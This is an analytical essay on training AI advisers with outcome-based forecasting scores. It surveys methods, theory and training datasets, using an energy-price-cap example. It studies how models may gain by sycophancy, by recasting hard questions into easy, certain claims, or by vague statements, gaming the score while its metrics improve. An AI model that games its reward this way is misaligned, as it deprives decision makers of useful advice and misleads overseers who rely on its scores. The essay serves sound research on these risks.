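# Bias toward quantifiable, fast-resolving questions when AI advisers are trained on outcomes

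## How advice is scored by outcomes, and which parts escape the score

Outcome-scored training rewards an AI model according to what later happened rather than whether the user liked the answer. The model makes a prediction, the developers find out what happened, and a formula turns the gap between the two into a reward. Research groups built several such systems in 2025 and 2026, mostly to forecast things like elections, court rulings and economic figures. The method also looks attractive for AI advisers, meaning language models that people consult before a decision, because a politician, for example, would presumably do better with an adviser that has a record of being right than with an agreeable one.

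Political advice contains more than predictions. Much of it concerns values, effects that take decades to show, or the choice of what to work on. These parts get outcome scores late or never, so it matters what happens to them while training improves the rest.

### One question, five parts

If a head of government asks an AI adviser whether to cap household energy prices this winter, a good answer has at least five parts.

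| Part of the answer | What the adviser might conclude | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term forecast | January inflation has a 70% chance of coming in above 3% | The official figure, a few weeks later |
| Effect of the cap | Inflation will be a point lower than with no cap | Nothing: the winter without a cap never happens |
| Long-run effect | Energy companies will invest less over ten years | Nothing directly; investment figures arrive after a decade |
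| Weighing | Relief for poor households now justifies the debt left to future taxpayers | No event |
| Framing | Price is the wrong target; badly insulated homes are the problem | No event |

Forecasters say a question *resolves* when its answer becomes publicly known, and call it *resolvable* if a fixed rule and date will settle it. The *horizon* is the time between the forecast and the resolution. A question about January inflation has a horizon of weeks, while one about total energy investment has a horizon of ten years. That is too long for a developer who wants to train a model this year, and by then many other things will have affected investment too.

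The effect of the cap never resolves, because the country gets only one winter, either with the cap or without it. Economists can estimate how the other winter would have gone, but somebody has to judge that estimate like any other argument. A forecast of inflation *if* the government brings in a cap does resolve once the cap exists, but it doesn't isolate the cap's effect, because governments tend to cap prices when prices are already climbing. The blogger Alexander (2026) illustrates this difference with elections and recessions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

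Weighing poor households against future taxpayers is a *value judgment*, a claim about what matters or how to trade one good against another. No event can settle it. Asking whether price is the right problem is part of *strategic framing*, the choice of which problem to address, which options to consider and over what period. Both rely on facts, and some of those facts do resolve, such as how many households fall behind on their bills by March. Some parts of the answer can therefore be scored only in part.

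### Why developers look past approval

The standard way to shape a chat assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers, developers train a *reward model* to predict which ones they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score highly. In principle this covers the whole energy memo, since a reader can have an opinion on any part of it. But that opinion may not reflect how the advice turns out. A head of government who already favours a cap may well like a memo that supports it when reading it in November, before anyone has paid for the cap.

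Researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy, meaning that the model affirms what the user already thinks even when this conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy often increases after preference training, which developers added to reduce misbehaviour. The paper also cites public accounts, including OpenAI's, that attribute such lapses to giving too much weight to short-term approval.

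Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried an early remedy designed for advice in *RLHS*. They argue that a person who rates advice immediately is rating a guess about how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can bias this guess. They therefore delayed the rating until after a simulated outcome (RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products and picks one. A separate language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks the 8K resolution they needed. A rater, also a language model in the main experiments, compares the chatbot's answers only after this outcome is known. The simulator may be wrong about the world, but its mistakes do not depend on the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is.

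The researchers then tested two versions of one model on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. One version had learned from immediate ratings and the other from hindsight. People at first rated them almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of five. After they found out whether the product met their requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The researchers measured regret by letting buyers return the product, and the regret rate was 64% for the version trained on immediate ratings and 23% for the one trained on hindsight.

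That is a large effect, and about as clear evidence against relying on immediate approval as a small experiment can provide. But the experiment was set in a shop, where the outcome was a line in a product table that the chatbot could see and the customer could not. Restaurant and course advice, the settings used only in simulation, work the same way. To score advice on the energy cap, the simulator would have to guess ten years of investment decisions, and those guesses would become the training signal. Liang and colleagues also expect trouble with complex processes over long periods.

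Unlike pure outcome scoring, their method has a rater judge the result, so preferences can still affect the score. A shopper has one set of preferences to consult, but poor households and future taxpayers want different things from the cap, so the rater would have to take a side.

### Training on the outcome itself

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) removed the rater. It builds on a method that works well for mathematics and code, where a *verifier* (a program or model that checks an answer against a known correct result) returns the reward. World events have no known answer when the question is asked, but the outcome later provides one without anyone having to label it.

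The researchers freeze a collection of news articles at a cut-off date, say 1 December. An automated pipeline then writes a yes-or-no question about something due to resolve after that date, such as whether January inflation will exceed 3%. The model is given only the question and the news up to the cut-off. The event is already over by the time of training, but it happened after the model's earlier training data ended, so the model cannot have memorized the outcome.

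The model now answers the same question four times, each time writing out its reasoning and finishing with a probability. A second language model, which never sees these forecasts and does not change during training, reads later news and determines what happened. The researchers discard questions it cannot resolve with high confidence. Each of the four probabilities then gets a score.

The score has to be a *proper scoring rule*, one under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting its true belief. The best known is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p. The expected score is

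q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero only when p equals q, so raising the number to sound decisive, or lowering it to stay safe, worsens the score on average.

Turtel and colleagues used another proper rule, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who says 50% gets −0.69 either way, while one who says 99% and is wrong gets −4.6. Rules of this kind reward *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so things called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They also reward what Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call sharpness. A forecaster who always gives the historical average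 may be perfectly calibrated but lacks sharpness, because the forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others.

To train the model on these scores, the researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question with each other. Suppose the four probabilities were 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%, and inflation did exceed 3%. The log scores are −0.60, −0.43, −0.29 and −0.16, with a mean of −0.37. Subtracting the mean gives −0.23, −0.06, +0.08 and +0.21. Training then makes the reasoning behind the 75% and 85% answers more likely and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. Because all four answers are to the same question, the comparison removes the effect of the question's difficulty.

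On that single question, the most confident answer scores best, whether or not the evidence justified that confidence. If inflation had come in at 2.9%, the least confident answer would have scored best. The honest probability scores best only over many questions, so the method needs thousands of them (5,120 here).

Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Training improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so before training the model did barely better than that. Training also halved its calibration error. After training, it beat an untrained model of the same family about seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

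Other groups have built similar systems. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version in which agents search the web, forecast, and learn from outcomes over eight consecutive days of training. The reward in *AlphaBet* (2026) is the negative Brier score plus a bonus for correctly formatted answers and valid tool calls.

In Turtel and colleagues' design, the model answers a question that someone else wrote with a single probability. The training update affects every word of the reasoning behind that answer, but no one grades the reasoning itself. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) explicitly makes the same choice, so the scoring rule alone determines the reward. A chain of thought that ignored poor households would lose no reward if it produced a good inflation forecast. This training scores only the top row of the five in the table.

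### How good the forecasts have become

This matters because AI forecasts are now about as good as the best human forecasts. They are usually compared with those of superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people with an unusually good record. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the main comparison, a test called ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that as of autumn the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI systems scored 68.8, on a scale where constant 50-50 answers earn 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Ordinary people average 62.8.

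The human figure dates from 2024, and the institute admits that the statistical method it uses to link that figure to the present becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* takes the criticism further. Good Judgment has a stake because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but it makes a specific objection that the superforecasters in the sample worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better.

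A more recent comparison, from Metaculus tournaments, avoids the frozen baseline by having ten professional forecasters and the best bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus reported that the bots trailed the professionals by an average of about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the gap had fallen to 0.26 by summer, far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On questions of this type, the top human forecasters and the top bots perform roughly equally well.

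"Of this type" is an important qualification. Typical examples from Metaculus are how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench's questions are also unlike the ones decision makers bring to Good Judgment. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company and rates the bots highly, concedes that decision makers often do not know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They need to know why the outcome is likely and what would change that.

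### Under the lamp

The streetlight effect is the habit of looking where measurement is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a street lamp because the light is better there.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) raises a version of this worry, that people may be able to use a model's full abilities for easy-to-measure goals but not for hard-to-measure ones, because it is difficult to supply a training signal for the latter. The essay presents this as a possibility and does not test it experimentally. It also recommends more training on forecasts, to make AI better at understanding the world and not merely at building things. Forecasts are harder to score than software, but much easier to score than answers to the question of what a country owes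 its future taxpayers.

Applied to outcome-scored advice, the worry breaks into three claims that need different evidence.

*Selection* is the claim that training questions over-represent what resolves quickly and clearly, so a model practises repeatedly on January inflation and never on ten-year investment. Anyone with access to the training sets can check this by counting the questions of each kind.

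*Neglect* holds that the unscored parts of the advice stay weak, get worse, or become vague. For example, the inflation forecast improves while the passage on households and taxpayers remains a paragraph of platitudes. Checking this requires grading the unscored parts before and after training, but developers began training on outcomes because graders are unreliable.

*Recasting* is replacing the question asked with one that is easier to check but less relevant. The head of government asks whether to cap prices, for example, and the model predicts what inflation will be in January. The reply may be accurate and well calibrated, and a busy reader might not notice the switch.

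Selection, neglect and recasting can each occur without the others. Even extreme selection could be harmless if practice on inflation figures builds habits of weighing evidence that carry over to slower questions. Turtel and colleagues found some carry-over from machine-written questions to human-written ones, but both kinds were yes-or-no questions with checkable answers. Neglect can occur without recasting, since a model can address all five parts of the energy question and be good at only one. Recasting could also arise without any outcome scores in training, for instance if users like answers with numbers in them. Seeing a model swap the energy question for an easier one would therefore not, by itself, show that outcome scores were the cause.

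## Theory: what a score on one part of an answer does to the rest

Economists studied how measuring one part of a job affects the unmeasured parts long before anyone trained a language model on outcomes. Their theory is about paid workers, so it needs some adapting to models, but it identifies when scoring the inflation forecast would harm the passage about future taxpayers and when it would help. Simple arithmetic about scoring rules then shows when a model gains by answering a different question from the one asked.

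### Paying for half a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder. Opponents prefer a fixed salary because they expect teachers paid by test scores to drill basic skills and neglect what the tests miss, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Standard economic models could not easily explain the opponents' position, because they gave the worker only one task, and with one task there is little apparent reason to ignore a good measure of performance.

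Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker two tasks. A teacher, for example, puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures, and t₂ into higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The school can pay only for the first, but the teacher will do some of the second anyway, because people often enjoy their work up to a point. The outcome depends on whether effort on one task makes effort on the other harder or easier for the teacher. If an hour of drill leaves less time and energy for discussing a poem, economists call the two tasks substitutes. If the teacher learns from drill which pupils are struggling, and this makes the discussion easier to run, the tasks are complements.

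The teacher keeps adding unpaid effort until a little more would become a burden. It follows that one extra unit of t₁ changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂. Here C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes tiring by itself. Write B₁ and B₂ for what the school gains from a little more of each kind of teaching. Leaving aside a correction for noisy tests and for teachers' dislike of risk, the best rate of pay for test results is

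B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

Suppose an hour of discussion is worth three times as much as an hour of drill, and each extra hour of drill displaces half an hour of discussion. Measured in hours of drill, the school gains 1 and loses 1.5, so it should pay nothing for test results, or even discourage drill. If each extra hour of drill instead adds half an hour of discussion, the school gains 2.5, and it should reward test scores more strongly than a school that cared only about test scores.

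The most extreme case in their paper is a builder working on someone's home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder can shift effort freely between punctuality and these other qualities, and that a job done without care is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the builder to put all their effort into it, so the best contract is a fixed fee. With no bonus at stake, the builder doesn't mind how the effort is divided and is willing to do what the owner asks. An AI adviser may similarly be able to follow an instruction to consider future taxpayers, as long as no reward favors doing otherwise.

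### From wages to training updates

A language model doesn't get tired or receive pay. Its closest equivalent to pay is the training update, which makes every part of a high-scoring answer more likely, including the parts that weren't scored. If a good inflation forecast earns a high score, the update also makes a paragraph about taxpayers in the same answer more likely, whether that paragraph is thoughtful or empty.

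For a small update that simply reweights whole answers by their reward, the effect on the average quality of the unscored part is roughly

change in unscored quality ≈ step size × covariance(unscored quality, reward).

The covariance is positive if, among the answers the model now gives, those with better forecasts also tend to have better passages on taxpayers. Training then improves both. If better forecasts tend to come with worse passages, the covariance is negative, and training makes the passages worse as the forecasts improve. If the two are unrelated, the passages stay about as good as they were, apart from some random drift. With only four answers to a question, the one with the best forecast may happen to have the worst passage on taxpayers, and the update reinforces both. Most of these coincidences cancel out over thousands of questions.

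The covariance therefore plays the same role as the link between the teacher's two tasks. Training changes an unscored quality only through its covariance with the scored one. In a real model, the effect also extends across questions, because the same weights produce every answer. An update on a scored question about inflation slightly changes how the model answers an unscored question about fairness.

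Some skills would help with both the scored part of an answer and the rest. Checking how earlier price caps worked out, or noticing that a source has an interest in the answer, should improve both a forecast of January inflation and a judgment about ten years of investment. But the parts also compete for space, because if the model has room for 800 words, any it uses on past inflation figures can't be used to discuss poor households. A habit of answering every question with a single number would also suit the forecast better than it would suit a conflict between households and taxpayers. Theory can't determine which effect is larger, so training experiments are needed.

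Holmstrom and Milgrom propose dividing the job. In their model, an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first. A developer could likewise train one model to forecast and train another differently to query the forecaster and write the memo. This division costs less with software than with staff. The second model would still have to choose which questions to send to the forecaster, and no outcome score would measure whether it had chosen the right ones.

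### Honest answers to easier questions

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score on a given question by reporting their honest probability, but this guarantee doesn't cover which question they choose to answer. A calibrated forecaster who honestly reports p still expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p), which reflects the uncertainty of the event. A forecaster who can choose the question can reduce that loss by picking one whose answer is nearly certain.

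A 95% forecast has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A 60% forecast has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, about five times as much. Both forecasts are honest and calibrated, but the 60% forecast may be far more useful to someone making a decision.

The essay *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020) raises this problem for human tournaments, arguing that people who want a good Brier score should avoid uncertain questions even when they know the true probabilities exactly. A forecaster with an average score of 0.16 would, on average, worsen it by answering a question with a true probability between 20% and 80%. The essay's own rule gives 40% to 60% here, which is too narrow. It suggests making everyone answer every question, or using the crowd's forecast for any they skip. Scoring people by how far they beat the crowd would still give them an incentive to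 be selective, since they would look for questions on which the crowd is badly wrong, though the essay says this isn't necessarily a problem.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, use a differently shaped score with the same property. Their model, OpenForecaster, answers questions such as who will be Ukraine's next prime minister. It gives a name and the probability q that the name is right. The score is 1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the name's true chance is p, the expected score is

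p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Honest reporting is again best, because the last term is zero only when q equals p, and the expected score is then p². This is a good incentive on a fixed question, since the model does best by naming the most likely person and saying how likely that person is. But p² is about 0.90 for a 95% claim and 0.36 for a 60% claim, so a model that could choose its own question would score higher by choosing the easy one. The full training reward combines this score with accuracy, because Chandak and colleagues found that the score alone hurt exploration on hard questions. Accuracy also rises with p, so adding it does not remove the advantage of easy questions.

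Neither OpenForecaster nor Turtel and colleagues' model could choose its questions in training. Both were trained with GRPO, which compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cancelled out and the model was not penalized for getting a hard one.

Suppose instead that the developers ask for a full memo on the energy cap and score whatever checkable claim it contains. The model writes four memos. In two of them, it predicts that January inflation will be above 1%, which is nearly certain and of little use. In the other two, it predicts that fewer households will be behind on their energy bills in March than in December, which matters a great deal to the decision. All the probabilities are calibrated, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

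| Memo | Claim | Probability | Expected reward | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inflation above 1% | 95% | −0.0475 | +0.096 |
| B | Inflation above 1% | 95% | −0.0475 | +0.096 |
| C | Fewer households behind on bills | 60% | −0.24 | −0.096 |
| D | Fewer households behind on bills | 60% | −0.24 | −0.096 |

On average, then, training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, even when C and D turn out to be right. If both claims come true, A and B each get −0.0025, while C and D each get −0.16. C and D score higher only when inflation is 1% or lower, which happens about one time in twenty. With the OpenForecaster score, the expected gap between the two kinds of memo is 0.54 instead of 0.19.

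Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores. In a two-against-two split like this one, that would turn any gap into +1 and −1, so even a slightly easier claim would be reinforced as strongly as a much easier one. Chandak and colleagues leave this step out because training is more stable without it.

The model's output in this example contains no lies. A developer who watched only the model's Brier score and calibration would see steady progress while the memos became less and less useful.

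A model can also avoid losing points by making vague statements. "Energy companies may reconsider their plans over time" cannot turn out wrong, so it loses no points when only checkable claims count. The strength of this incentive depends on where the scoring rule sets zero. If the developers add up Brier losses, every uncertain claim makes the total worse, and the best-scoring memo contains no checkable claims. With the OpenForecaster score, an honest claim scores p² on average, so a model would gain by filling the memo with safe predictions, while vague sentences would add nothing. In a comment under *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, David Manheim makes the general point that proper scoring rules can encourage or discourage declining to answer, depending on how the designers treat that option. Either way, the score doesn't distinguish a careful paragraph about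 future taxpayers from a platitude.

### Does machine learning favour what people can measure?

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent RLHF, made a much broader argument of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). He predicted that machine learning would increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than others, but the difference is larger for machine learning than for people and institutions. A civil servant can act on a vague request to be fair to future taxpayers, whereas a training run needs a score for each of thousands of attempts. Christiano argued that as AI grows more powerful, society will pursue measurable goals well past the point where they match what people want.

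Christiano returned to the subject in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he complained that developers reward AI for getting a high score instead of teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The 2019 argument did not depend on gaming. A system could pursue its measure faithfully and still do harm because the measure left something out. This older argument is more relevant to outcome-scored advice, since an official inflation figure is harder to manipulate than a human rater's judgment. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), but he gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

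A pseudonymous blogger, Grue_Slinky, objected that the 2019 argument had little evidence so far and little historical precedent, and that it was unclear why this kind of uneven progress deserved more attention than any other. None of these objections was meant to be decisive. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* illustrates the point about precedent with a case in which the user of a powerful new optimizer noticed at once that it was optimizing a bad measure. In the late 1940s, George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving linear optimization problems. He used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense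 diet.

Carl Shulman was similarly confident in the comments under Christiano's essay. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage from things like click-maximizing social media. He thought a world stuck halfway was unstable. In the same discussion, Christiano agreed that people would probably avoid the most overt failures. He worried about cases where everything still looks fine on the measures people check, and where the facts needed to see the problem are too complicated for them to understand.

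Advice on the energy cap is closer to Christiano's case than to Dantzig's. Any head of government would notice an error like Dantzig's 500 gallons of vinegar, but a memo with an excellent inflation forecast and two bland sentences on future taxpayers looks ordinary, and the reader may never find out what a better one would have contained. It is also easy to explain here why this kind of uneven progress should matter more than others, because developers who train on outcomes have chosen to reward only what resolves. The strongest of the three objections was the lack of evidence. Since 2019, the growth of sycophancy under preference training has provided some evidence, but it concerns approval, not outcomes.

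### Is good judgment mostly prediction?

There is a more optimistic way to look at all this. Decision theory, in its usual form, values an action by adding up its possible outcomes:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × how good the outcome is).

The second factor contains the values, and everything else is prediction. So if somebody supplies the core values, better forecasts should improve judgment in general, and training on outcomes would teach an adviser nearly everything it needs. Chandak and colleagues lean toward this view when they describe the highest-stakes choices as inherently forward-looking and suggest that open-ended forecasting could transform policy making.

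In the energy cap example, the near-term forecast fits this approach. So does the effect of the cap, which is the difference between two predictions, one for a winter with the cap and one for a winter without it. Only one of those winters will happen, so only one of the predictions can be scored. Training on winters that happen probably improves predictions about winters that don't, since both draw on the same knowledge of energy markets, but if it didn't, the scores would not show it.

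Predicting the long-run effect may be a different kind of prediction. Next month's inflation usually resembles this month's, so a forecaster can do fairly well by extrapolating. Whether energy companies invest over the next ten years depends partly on whether they expect another cap, and last month's figures don't help much in predicting that.

The optimistic view is stronger than it may seem on how to weigh poor households against future taxpayers. Two ministers who disagree about what the country owes its future taxpayers may really disagree about interest rates, or about how many families will fall into debt without a cap, and good forecasts would narrow that disagreement. They would still have to decide how much relief today justifies how much debt tomorrow, which the optimist has already set aside as a core value. But an adviser needs to explain that trade-off to the head of government,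 including who bears which cost. A model trained to predict could instead forecast which policy voters will prefer in the spring. That forecast is easy to score, but it doesn't show whether the policy is fair.

Framing is a bigger problem, because the formula adds up outcomes for the actions on a list and takes the list as given. If the list contains "cap" and "no cap", perfect predictions will identify the better of the two but won't add insulation as an option. A good forecaster would probably know that bills stay high in badly insulated homes, and would see the advantage of insulation once somebody proposed it. Outcome scores can even reward some of the inventiveness needed to propose it. OpenForecaster, for example, has to come up with its own candidate answers instead of choosing between yes and no. But another model writes the question, and OpenForecaster gets no credit for identifying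 a more useful one.

So the optimists are right that much of political advice is prediction. Three of the five parts of the energy answer are predictions, and facts can settle much of the argument about the other two. But a system like Turtel and colleagues' scores only the near-term forecast. Because so much of the rest is also prediction, it is more likely to draw on the same skills, which is a reason to worry less about neglect. This doesn't reduce the worry about recasting, where the model predicts well and the problem is what it predicts.

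### When each problem should appear

A model can recast questions in response to the score only if it is free to choose its claims. When developers fix the questions, a model can't raise its score by switching to easier ones. If models trained this way still recast questions, there must be another cause, perhaps a habit, carried over from training, of ending every answer with a probability even when the question doesn't call for one. When a model picks its own claims and developers score them all on the same scale, recasting should appear and grow with training. The stated probabilities should move towards 0 or 1 and the Brier score should improve, while the claims become less relevant to the decision.

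Even when the questions are fixed, scoring only one part of an answer can lead a model to neglect the rest, though in theory the rest could also improve. The passage on taxpayers should improve if it draws on the same skills as the forecast, stay about the same if it doesn't, and get worse if the two compete. Competition for space would be the easiest cause to test, by letting the trained model write a longer answer. If the passage recovers, the forecast was taking up space the passage needed. If it stays poor, training has probably changed how the model handles such questions.

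## What the training questions look like

The claim about selection is the easiest of the three to check, because several research groups have published their questions or described how they chose them. The most informative case is OpenForesight, the dataset Chandak and colleagues built to train OpenForecaster. They counted the questions left after each stage of filtering, which shows what they removed and, roughly, why.

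### From 248,321 articles to 52,183 questions

The researchers started with 248,321 English-language news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. Forbes supplied 44% of them and the Hindustan Times 32%. The rest came from the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN.

For each article, a language model wrote three questions that someone could have asked before the news broke, along with the answers. Each answer had to be one to three words long, appear word for word in the article and concern something that had already happened. The model could not use anything the article described as likely or as an estimate as an answer. A second model then checked the questions, chose the best one from each article and rewrote any that gave away the answer.

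| Stage | Questions left | Removed at this stage | Main reason for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 744,963 | | |
| Validity check | 295,274 | 449,689 | The article does not clearly settle the answer |
| One question per article | 157,260 | 138,014 | Another question from the same article was better |
| Leaked answers | 150,500 | 6,760 | The question's text still contained the answer |
| Answer type | 62,279 | 88,221 | The answer is a number |
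| Date | 52,183 | 10,096 | The question resolved before 2024 |

The validity check caused 65% of all the losses. Unclear resolution matters most at this stage, but the check also rejected questions in the past tense, questions with more than one right answer, answers that were too long or numeric, and plain mistakes, such as an answer that the article didn't support. The 65% therefore doesn't measure how often a topic was hard to score, because a question about an election, for example, could be rejected for being badly written.

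The total also understates selection. The researchers told the first model to write only questions that the article settled, so it had no reason to write one about whether a policy was fair. Much of the selection therefore happened before the count began, when the researchers chose news articles as their source and wrote the instructions.

The next two stages, choosing one question per article and removing leaked answers, have little to do with whether a question can resolve. The first stage made the set more varied. In the second, more than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer in their text, and rewriting fixed about 90% of these.

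Strict filtering improved the model's forecasting. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse, perhaps because it learned to spot leaked answers. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed. A developer who loosened the rules to let in vaguer questions might well get a worse forecaster.

The answer-type stage removed 59% of the questions that reached it, because their answers were numbers. Of the remaining answers, about 45% are names of people and another 20% are locations, with small shares for things like colours, currencies and months.

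This dataset shows that outcome scoring needs answers that resolve clearly, but those answers don't have to be numbers. The name of the next energy minister, for example, is easy to check. Total energy investment over the next ten years is a number, but nobody can check it until the ten years are over. Chandak and colleagues wanted to predict discrete events, and their right-or-wrong grading suits names better than figures, since a strict grader would mark a forecast of 3.1% inflation wrong if the actual rate was 3.2%. Other developers keep numbers by turning them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether inflation will exceed 3%.

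The instructions called for questions whose answers would affect many people, and when several questions from one article passed every check, the second model was supposed to keep the one with the greatest impact. But it compared only questions that had already passed, so it would keep a trivial question with a clear answer over an important one with an unclear answer. The remaining questions include which US state would first require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms and in which month Marvel would release its *Fantastic Four* film.

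### Four smaller datasets

Turtel and colleagues made 5,620 yes-or-no questions for *Future-as-Label*, including 500 for testing. The questions cover areas such as politics, economics and company decisions, and their horizons range from days to several weeks.

Turtel and colleagues' pipeline wrote each question from earlier news before looking up the answer, while OpenForesight's started from the answer and worked backwards. Working backwards can produce questions that nobody would have thought to ask. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example from an older news-based dataset, which asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. They estimate that more than 90% of that dataset was too specific in this way, though they acknowledge that the estimate is subjective. Writing questions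 in advance avoids this problem, but some of those questions never get a clear answer. Turtel and colleagues discarded these, so their set also favours clear outcomes.

Two teams took their questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used 2,113 yes-or-no questions for training and 265 for testing in *Do Your Own Research*. They kept a question only if trading in it had reached $5,000 and the market price implied a probability between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, which they set 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. About 40% of the training questions concern politics, 34% concern cryptocurrency or finance, and the rest include weather and technology.

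The price rule removes questions with near-certain answers, such as whether inflation will stay above 1%, which would give a forecaster easy points. It doesn't remove unimportant questions, and the trading rule favours questions that interest bettors.

*AlphaBet* trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events, 645 of which had more than two possible outcomes. The model forecast each event on several dates, making 3,965 forecasts in all. Half of the forecasts in the training set had a horizon of 8 days or less, and the median horizon was 10 days in the validation set and 6 in the test set. These medians don't show how long a typical event stayed open, because an event open for two months might contribute one forecast made 50 days before it closed and another made three days before.

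The last dataset is for testing forecasters, not training them, but its builders at the forecasting company FutureSearch aimed for consequential questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how their AI agents searched the web and turned 2,500 starting texts into 14,073 questions. They kept 1,499, each with the top rating from three separate checks, for quality, for clarity and for whether another AI agent would be able to resolve it. The last check matters because resolving questions by hand is slow. An expert with AI assistance took an average of 13 minutes per question, and at that rate resolving OpenForesight's questions would take more than 11,000 hours.

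| Dataset | Source | Questions | Form of answer | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight (Chandak and colleagues) | News | 52,183 | A name, place or other short phrase | At least a day on paper; the supplied news stops a month before resolution |
| *Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues) | News | 5,120 | Yes or no | Days to several weeks |
| *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi and colleagues) | Polymarket | 2,113 | Yes or no | 7 to 90 days |
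| *AlphaBet* | Polymarket | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasts | Yes or no, or a choice from a list | Median 8 days |
| FutureSearch (Bosse and colleagues) | News and company forecasts | 1,499, for testing only | Yes or no | About two weeks to three months |

### Plenty of politics, little about what policies do

Prediction markets have skewed topics because their users choose what to bet on. According to Paleka and colleagues, Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency prices and sports. Manifold, a similar site that uses play money, has many personal questions, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that day. Markets in general have too many questions about American politics, economics and sport. Paleka and colleagues add that the skew can get worse when researchers keep only the questions that resolve within their test period. The benchmark ForecastBench is also skewed, leaning heavily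 towards security and defence. Its questions from public databases follow a few templates, such as whether conflict in a certain region will increase by a certain date.

Political questions are common in the training sets. They make up two-fifths of Afifi and colleagues' set. In the FutureSearch set, regulation and policy account for 22% of the questions and American government for another 13%, followed by economics, international security and court cases. These figures count against the idea that selection simply means models practise on sport and never on government.

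Most of the political questions that Bosse and colleagues list as examples are about whether an institution will do something by a deadline. They include whether a British sentencing bill would become law by the end of 2025, whether American regulators would approve a drug for dry eyes and whether the International Monetary Fund would complete a review of its loan to Pakistan. They don't cover whether the sentencing law will reduce crime, which a minister would want to know before supporting it. A few others track conditions in the world, such as the number of measles cases, but only up to December.

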